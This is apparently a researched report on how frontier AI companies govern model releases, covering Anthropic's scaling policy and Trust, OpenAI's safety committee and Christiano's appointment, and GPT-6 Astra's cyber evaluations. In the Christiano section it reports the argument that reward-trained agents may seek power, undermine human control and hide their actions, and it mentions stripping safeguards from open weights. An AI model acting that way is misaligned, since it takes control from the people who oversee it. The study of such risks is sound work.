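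The one important exception is when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the policy's term for the argument that a dangerous model adds little to the overall risk because other companies' models are about as dangerous. In that case, both the board of directors and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either could block it.

The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument has played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy, so the officer could be the first to decide whether the directors and trustees get a vote. Both groups receive the report either way and could dispute the officer's interpretation, but only after the executives had made their decision.

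Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. A review is compulsory if a report covers models over the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The officer, the chief executive, the directors or the trustees can each determine that the public version leaves out such information. The reviewers get the report up to a week after the directors and trustees do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their criticism could therefore arrive after the decision, though Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the directors and trustees consider a report.

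### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability to give the company time to prepare. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan approved by "appropriate corporate governance bodies". The framework's examples were the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both within Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

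These councils had more formal authority than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, since they approved plans rather than just commenting on them. But the framework did not specify which council had to approve which plan. A company with three possible approvers can send a difficult case to the one most likely to agree, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had. The company already reviewed safety cases before external launches, and a September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

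Other developers more clearly leave the decision to management. Meta's February 2025 framework has senior decision-makers review the evidence researchers collect, and Microsoft's, from the same month, gives the decision to executive officers or their delegates. xAI's August 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Naming a responsible person helps when something goes wrong but does little to restrain a chief executive who outranks that person.

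| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Board of directors | Test findings for each major model |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, other staff and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the directors and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board of directors, under its general authority | Risk Reports, with redactions, and a roadmap of safety goals |
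| Google DeepMind (2025 versions) | Safety and research teams | One or more councils | No separate body named; senior management and Alphabet's directors keep their general authority | Model cards and, for some models, a separate safety report |

### Three lines of defence

Many large companies manage risk with "three lines of defence", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors has helped to spread. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk and who must manage it day to day. The second line is specialists who set standards for the first and challenge its judgement. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board of directors, which oversees all three.

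The first line includes the researchers who train a model, the managers who launch it and the chief executives who make the final decision. It also includes Meta's senior decision-makers, Microsoft's executive officers and xAI's risk owners. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in the second line because it challenges other people's plans without running the product. Google DeepMind's councils are also in the second line, at least when their members are not responsible for the model under review. The Frontier Risk Council is an outside adviser and is not part of the three lines. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Trust are above the three lines.

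The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to assign to one line because approving a model is a first-line decision, while interpreting the rules and checking that employees follow them is second-line work. The officer may have to judge whether a decision he or she signed complied with the policy. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting employees report a suspected violation to someone other than the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one possible recipient must be a director.

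The third line is the least developed. About once a year, Anthropic has an outside firm check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a report without assessing whether they were right to sign it. The outside reviewers of Risk Reports examine the reasoning, but they assess particular reports, not how well the whole system works. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could not fill this gap because it would be auditing its own advice.

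### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

The second line depends on people who can assess a model's dangers and are free to report what they find. OpenAI announced a Preparedness team to do this in October 2023. The first version of its framework followed in December and established the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed the report and wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, and that different people were responsible for biological and cyber risks.

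OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication. The spokesperson said OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The publication added the response to the article and admitted it should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when the article was updated.

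The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the work, as now organised, is still done by a team. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. That could be enough if she has the time and staff to connect the findings. Connecting them matters because dangers can combine. For example, a model's hacking skills might look manageable to a cyber specialist who does not know how well the model can improve itself.

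Which teams the specialists work in also matters. If they work in teams that build models, their managers may be the people who most want the next launch, and the second line would start to merge with the first. It is unclear from public accounts whether this has happened. The Safety Advisory Group's directors and colleagues could find out by asking who sets the specialists' pay and who may edit their reports.

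### Rules that depend on competitors

A framework can name who decides but leave unclear what they must do, especially when its rules depend on other companies. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the level of danger in the world has changed, judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. AiNews reports a further condition, that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the industry norm. This condition would offer less protection if the whole industry cut back, because the norm would fall too. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also warned that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

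Anthropic once had a firmer rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The pause was never quite automatic. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use interim measures if it could not introduce the full safeguards immediately, but those measures had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, regardless of what competitors were doing.

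Version 3.0 removed that pledge in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* summarised the new position as a refusal to stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. The policy itself distinguishes several situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
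| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor with weak safeguards is level or close behind | No specific commitment to delay |
| A competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

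"Highly capable" here means above the threshold for automated AI research. The hypothetical model that might help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger either commitment to delay unless Anthropic's models had also crossed that threshold. For the weapons risk, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

The company changed its policy because of the third situation. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) extends the argument to governments, writing that not building AI could hand it to authoritarian powers, although he also calls building it too fast "reckless".

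The argument depends on how likely a careful company is to lead the field and how much its lead would reduce the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if a careful company leads and 10% if a careless one does. While the careful company keeps working, it has a 60% chance of leading, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%. If it pauses and its chance of leading falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.4%.

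The answer changes if the careful company's progress is partly why the careless one rushes. Suppose that after the pause the careless company feels less pressure and takes more care, and the risk when it leads falls from 10% to 6%. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.8%, and the pause helps. It helps as long as the risk when the careless company leads falls below about 6.7%. The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on how much each company's speed drives the others, which nobody has measured well.

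The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the effect is large. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence encourages others to race too, and that a company can set a good example from second place. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first, so Anthropic can point out that its example has worked before. But if other companies copy Anthropic's commitments, they may also copy its decision to drop one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says the company broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination harder, although he credits it with admitting the change openly.

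The new rules also make an oversight board's job harder. Under the old pledge, a director could ask whether safeguards were adequate and, if not, insist that the company stop. The meaning of "adequate" was debatable, but the question was about Anthropic's own models. A director who has to judge marginal risk must also know how capable competitors' models are, how well those companies protect them and how they would react to a delay. Management will usually supply that information. Anthropic expects that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in. In a companion post, thezvi calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", but he counts the directors' and trustees' opportunities to veto a decision among the parts that matter most.

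Those vetoes are a serious answer to the criticism, because they give Anthropic's directors and trustees a vote in exactly the cases where the company relies on competitors' behaviour to justify a risk. But Anthropic has not given them a standard for deciding how to vote. They could write one themselves before a finished model and a launch date put pressure on them, for example by specifying what evidence about competitors they would accept.

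The old rules were also less fixed than they looked, because a board could weaken a rule without breaking it by approving changes to it. After Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late in the policy's first year, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the main danger came from users getting around the safeguards and not from stolen models. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard.

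Anthropic has since shown that it can pause without having pledged to do so. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. WPXI reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it shows no obvious sign that investors objected to the decision.

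In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. He still regards stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants governments to block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a law would restore something like Anthropic's old rule and extend it to competitors. For now the delay is voluntary. Amodei said it would continue if the company was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, but the policy gives the directors no agreed measure of how much progress would be enough.

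## Which boards stand above management at the leading AI companies?

At most companies, only the board of directors could stop a chief executive from ending a voluntary delay he had announced. OpenAI has added a committee that can hold back a particular model, and Anthropic has added a trust that chooses most of its directors. Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have more conventional boards, and at most of them one or two founders dominate the votes that elect the directors.

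### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its first Safety and Security Committee in mid-2024. Chief executive Sam Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations. That September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, OpenAI replaced it with a committee that did not include him and that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the new committee's chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

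A full board can normally take back the powers it has delegated to a committee. OpenAI's committee gained some protection in October 2025, when the company reorganised. OpenAI had first proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. It later settled on turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control and hold a stake of about 26%, which Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion.

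The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Both agreed not to object in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety:

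- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI's development and deployment of models.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area.
- The committee can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
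- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that its directors regularly get, plus anything more they get about safety and security.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

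The power to halt a release even when the model is below the thresholds is especially useful because management writes the thresholds and runs the tests. If a model scores just under the "High" level in biology but committee members suspect that the testers gave up too early, the committee can hold the model back without first proving that it reached that level.

The memorandum is less clear about what happens before a release. It describes safeguards "up to and including" halting a release, but does not mention stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from employees. The approval right may cover those decisions too, since it extends to development. However, that depends on the wording of the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

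If the company ignored the committee, the nonprofit could sue under the contract or dismiss the company's directors, whom it alone appoints. California's attorney general could also take OpenAI to court in San Francisco. Neither OpenAI nor the state can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

The nonprofit's own board is the more likely source of weakness. It must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his approval under the memorandum. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board alone decides whether to give them up. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, which requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general. He could object in that time, but he would need legal grounds to block the change.

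The nonprofit's board also has a Mission and Strategy Committee, whose members must be available to meet the attorney general twice a year. The memorandum gives no role to a Mission Advisory Council, so any such council would need to get its authority elsewhere.

### What the committee has done

In November 2025, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In the interview, which appeared in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he also described a wide range of concerns for the committee, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights, agents that leak data by accident, and chatbots that harm people's mental health.

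Six months later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He also said that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a September 2026 update by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners that opposed the restructuring.

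This is some of the best public evidence that a board at a leading AI company has changed the timing of a release, but it leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and because of what danger. A delay could be a three-day wait for a missing document or a three-month wait for better protection against bioweapons. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything expensive.

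### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's research on preventing misalignment from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on model evaluation for the US government. He is still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and all matters involving OpenAI.

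Few people with so much technical knowledge of loss of control have sat on a company's board, and few directors have been so blunt about the danger. Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that they could be capable of this within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
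2. Automated researchers would then build better automated researchers. Within six months, algorithms could improve more than they have since the invention nearly a decade ago of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.
3. Companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could teach the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done, and recent incidents suggest that the danger is real.
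4. If a company builds a superintelligent system before it knows how to prevent this, people will probably lose control of the system permanently, and most of them could die.

If automated research sped itself up, companies and governments would have less time to notice and fix problems. This may not happen, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and automated researchers would still need computers to run experiments. Christiano thinks the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles, but he calls the evidence very uncertain.

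He puts the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the first year passes safely, those figures imply a risk of about 11.5% over the following two (1 − 0.85/0.96), or roughly 6% a year. He presents his estimates as beliefs, not as the output of a precise model.

Estimates like these could decide how a committee member votes. If a delay would remove one hundredth of the coming year's risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,500 on Christiano's figure, but by only 1 in a million for a colleague who puts the year's risk at 0.01%. That colleague might reasonably worry more about delaying the medical research or cyber defence that the model could help with. The rule against considering profit does not settle this disagreement, because OpenAI's mission covers the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

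Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will require coordination within and between countries. But he thinks a single developer can still do a great deal by strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk.

Christiano's appointment also bears on a commitment OpenAI had to meet by late October 2026. Delaware required at least two nonprofit directors without seats on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter fit that description. California's memorandum specifies a "current" nonprofit director in addition to Kolter, which a strict reader could take to mean someone already on the board in 2025. Even so, Christiano's seat seems to serve the rule's purpose.

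Two such directors may not be enough to control the committee. If its other three members are still those named in 2024, all three also belonged to the company's board as of September 2026. The memorandum does not give the committee's voting rule, but if the five members decide by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need one of those three to stop a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

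Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (quoted in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). That status permits directors to put safety ahead of profit in a particular case but does not require it. Anthropic therefore created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a trust that would elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

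Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and says that the arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's directors chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined later.

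Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised more than $107 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing put the Trust into a more complicated structure with five classes of shares, in which voting rights depend much more on share class than on money invested.

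| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | 49.9% of the votes on general matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Business partners, mainly Google and Amazon | Generally none |

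Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the single Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of them can therefore outvote every other shareholder on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. On a board of seven, for example, the Trust would fill at least four seats and the founders could decide the rest. This spreads power more widely than having a single dominant founder, since chief executive Dario Amodei has only one of the seven votes.

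Google and Amazon have very little say over Anthropic for the size of their stakes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) valued their non-voting shares at about $149 billion and $159 billion, respectively. They can still influence Anthropic because it needs their money and computing power, but they cannot vote out the directors chosen by its trustees.

The Trust is less able to resist the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they vote together. Employees' voting power depends almost entirely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. These pledges may make them less concerned about their own wealth, but their charities also gain when the share price rises.

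*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued earlier that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. The listing partly answers that objection because it gives the decisive votes to people who work at Anthropic and say they share its mission. But in a dispute over a dangerous model, the trustees would probably be opposing the managers who want to release it, and several of the founders are senior managers. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, much of the staff sided with him. A similar alliance of managers and staff at Anthropic could have the votes to override the Trust.

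The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left, the founders' and employees' special shares will disappear and the board will split into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. If one group comes up for election each year, a hostile investor would need at least two elections to win a majority. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds partly support his view. People who have run central banks or health charities know how to supervise an institution, but they may depend on others to tell them whether a test of deceptive behaviour was any good.

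Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a great deal about releasing products that can cause harm, but running Novartis is a full-time job. With only two members, the committee cannot settle a disagreement by a vote.

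The Trust has had the side effect of weakening another check. Because it elects most of the directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the exchange's usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. It could have left her off the committee to keep its directors as independent as possible.

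### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

As of 2024, Microsoft had explicitly put its board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee in charge of responsible AI. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at Meta, the board committees that oversaw the company's accounts also handled risk across the business. It makes sense for an audit committee to check whether a company follows its own rules, but its members usually have a background in finance and must discuss a new model's dangers in the same meetings as tax disputes and quarterly results.

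Who elects the directors may matter more than which committee they sit on. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the company's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose listing in June concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A director at one of these companies can be independent in the usual sense, with no job there and no business ties, and still need the founder's support to keep her seat. If she objected to a release that Zuckerberg or Musk wanted, she would be opposing both the chief executive and the controlling shareholder.

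Shareholders who disagree with such a founder can do little except complain or sell. The Straits Times notes that Meta for years resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. Zuckerberg could defeat the activists without persuading any other shareholder, though they might not have prevented the harm even if they had won a vote.

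Founder control can also favour caution, because a founder who wants to delay a model can accept a loss that other investors would punish. This is much of Anthropic's case for giving its own founders so many votes. But the same structure offers no protection if the founder changes his mind. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors can replace the chief executive more freely, but ordinary investors may be less patient with a long delay.

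Google DeepMind also has a parent company, Alphabet, whose directors could stop a release that DeepMind's leaders wanted or press for one they opposed. The internal councils that approve DeepMind's response plans have no protection against Alphabet comparable to the contract between OpenAI and its nonprofit.

### A committee that reviews models and a trust that chooses directors

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, and its overseers decide that the safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. At OpenAI, the committee could meet that week and require better safeguards without anyone having to lose their job. The company would breach a contract if it released the model without them.

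Anthropic's trustees could block the Risk Report if the company's case relied heavily on what competitors were doing. Otherwise, if all seven members of a hypothetical board favoured releasing a model, the trustees would need to persuade four of them to oppose it, or replace the four the Trust had elected. Customers would probably have been using the model for weeks by the time the new directors had read the evidence and overruled the chief executive.

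Over several years, the Trust could achieve more than a committee that reviews releases. Its directors can choose a new chief executive, tie executives' pay to safety, increase the budget for testing or reject a weaker safety policy. A release committee sees each model after the company has paid to build it and promised the product, so it could delay several models in a row without changing how the company builds the next one.

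| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A resolution of the nonprofit's board, a contract with the company and agreements with two states | Anthropic's charter and a special share |
| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board | The trustees |
| Main power | To require safeguards or halt a release | To elect and remove most of the directors |
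| Who could weaken it | The nonprofit's board, after notifying the attorneys general | The founders and employees together |
| Publicly known use | Two formal requests for a delay, and other delays through requests for information | Selecting directors and advising the company |

Anthropic has presented the Trust's distance from daily decisions as a strength. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Trustees who can act only through directors are less likely to cause a sudden crisis, but they are also less able to respond to one.

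OpenAI's nonprofit has both kinds of power on paper, because it also appoints and removes the company's directors. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be removing themselves if they replaced that board for ignoring the committee.

### Overlapping seats, financial interests and secrecy

The overlap between OpenAI's two boards is one of Not For Private Gain's main complaints. In early September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board. To address the overlap, the memorandum forbids directors to consider shareholders' profits in safety decisions and requires those who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer provides part of that training. CalMatters asked OpenAI what else would protect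 the nonprofit's independence, but OpenAI did not respond.

Separate duties are difficult to keep apart in practice. A director who spends the morning approving a sales forecast that depends on a new model cannot easily forget the forecast when her committee discusses the model that afternoon, even if the law limits the reasons she may give for her vote.

Not For Private Gain also objects to directors' business interests. Altman is the only member of management on the company's board, so a majority could count as independent. But the coalition says most directors have ties to OpenAI's business or to the wider industry. The two appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. The memorandum lets the company's board decide whether a relationship compromises a director's judgement.

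The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $200 billion in September, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit almost $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research or grants. Its directors could sincerely believe that avoiding such a loss served the public. Anthropic's trustees have no such financial interest in their company, but the founders and employees who can overrule them do.

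In May 2025, before the attorneys general settled their terms, OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's attorney general in response to a petition against its plans. It said that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the petition's legal arguments failed once the facts were fairly stated. OpenAI may be right about the law, but compliance does not show that directors with two roles will judge risk well. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the critics at Not For Private Gain, called the final arrangement contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

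The dispute is partly about whether the committee has any staff. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that helped write the coalition's 2026 update, told the Associated Press in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people. Almost a year later, the coalition found no public sign of dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

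The committee could fix this through the memorandum, which requires the company to lend the nonprofit whatever employees and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. If the committee still has no staff of its own, that is probably because the nonprofit has not insisted on it. Staff on loan from the company would have divided loyalties, though, so the nonprofit might do better to hire some of its own.

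Secrecy makes all these complaints harder to judge. OpenAI has not published the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority, and it has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so it is unclear whether a contract with the military would qualify. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, but outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

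Anthropic has faced the same criticism. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, describes its board and Trust as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The prospectus has since made the voting rules much clearer and shows that the largest corporate investors have almost no votes. It reveals less about how the trustees would use their power in a dispute.

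Kolter has a fair reason for keeping the committee's meetings confidential, since members may speak more freely in private and a published discussion of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But OpenAI could say how many releases the committee delayed, for how long and over what kind of risk without revealing those discussions or weaknesses. The company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to include this information.

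## How far can a board prevent misuse of a capable model?

A board has more power to prevent misuse at release than at any other point, because people need access to a model to misuse it. Before release, only the company's staff and a few outside testers have access, and afterwards millions of people may. Someone has to approve the launch, so the board can attach conditions to that decision. Because the executives want to go ahead, members can insist on seeing the evidence first. They can also choose an option between approving and blocking the launch, since a company can give some users more access than others.

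### The options before a release

| Option | Effect on misuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the release | Outsiders cannot use the model unless they steal it | Defenders and researchers lose a useful tool, and the company loses revenue |
| Delay the release | Nobody outside can misuse the model yet, and staff have time to improve safeguards | Competitors may launch first |
| Release with safeguards | The model refuses many dangerous requests, and monitors block some of the rest | Some harmful requests succeed and some legitimate ones fail |
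| Give some capabilities only to vetted users | Most people get a less dangerous version | Vetting is slow, and attackers may take over a vetted account |
| Keep the weights private | The company can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model | Outsiders cannot freely study or adapt the model |

A company can combine several of these. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to organisations it had approved. Dataconomy (2026) reported that there were around 50 of these organisations, and that OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, more widely, though still only to vetted users such as government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure.

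A board can debate how many defenders should have access to a capable model without much technical knowledge. More defenders can repair more flaws, but each new account is another one that attackers could hijack. If each account had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hijacked in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one hijacking would be about 5% with 50 accounts and about 86% with 2,000. A board might still prefer the larger group if 2,000 defenders would prevent far more harm than one intruder could cause.

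Publishing a model's weights permanently rules out most of the other options. Anyone who downloads the files can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests without the company seeing it. If the company discovers a new danger a month later, it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights deserves the strictest review because the company cannot reverse it. A board should ask what the model could do after a skilled person had removed its safeguards, and how much more it might do with the tools available in two or three years. Publication also lets independent researchers study a model closely and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. For a model far below any capability threshold, those benefits may well be decisive. For a more dangerous one, a board could first require several months of use on the company's own servers. If the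 wait proves unnecessary, the public has lost only those months.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and began the launch two days later.

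OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the most persuasive evidence, which came from long experiments on real software. The company's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser, and they could supervise it but not give it ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack. In a separate test, Astra worked out in less than 12 hours how an ordinary user could gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

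The standard tests were less informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after that data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

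Irregular, an outside company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra defeat targets that they considered hardened. OpenAI based its rating on this more worrying result, although the higher rating obliged it to do more work before the launch.

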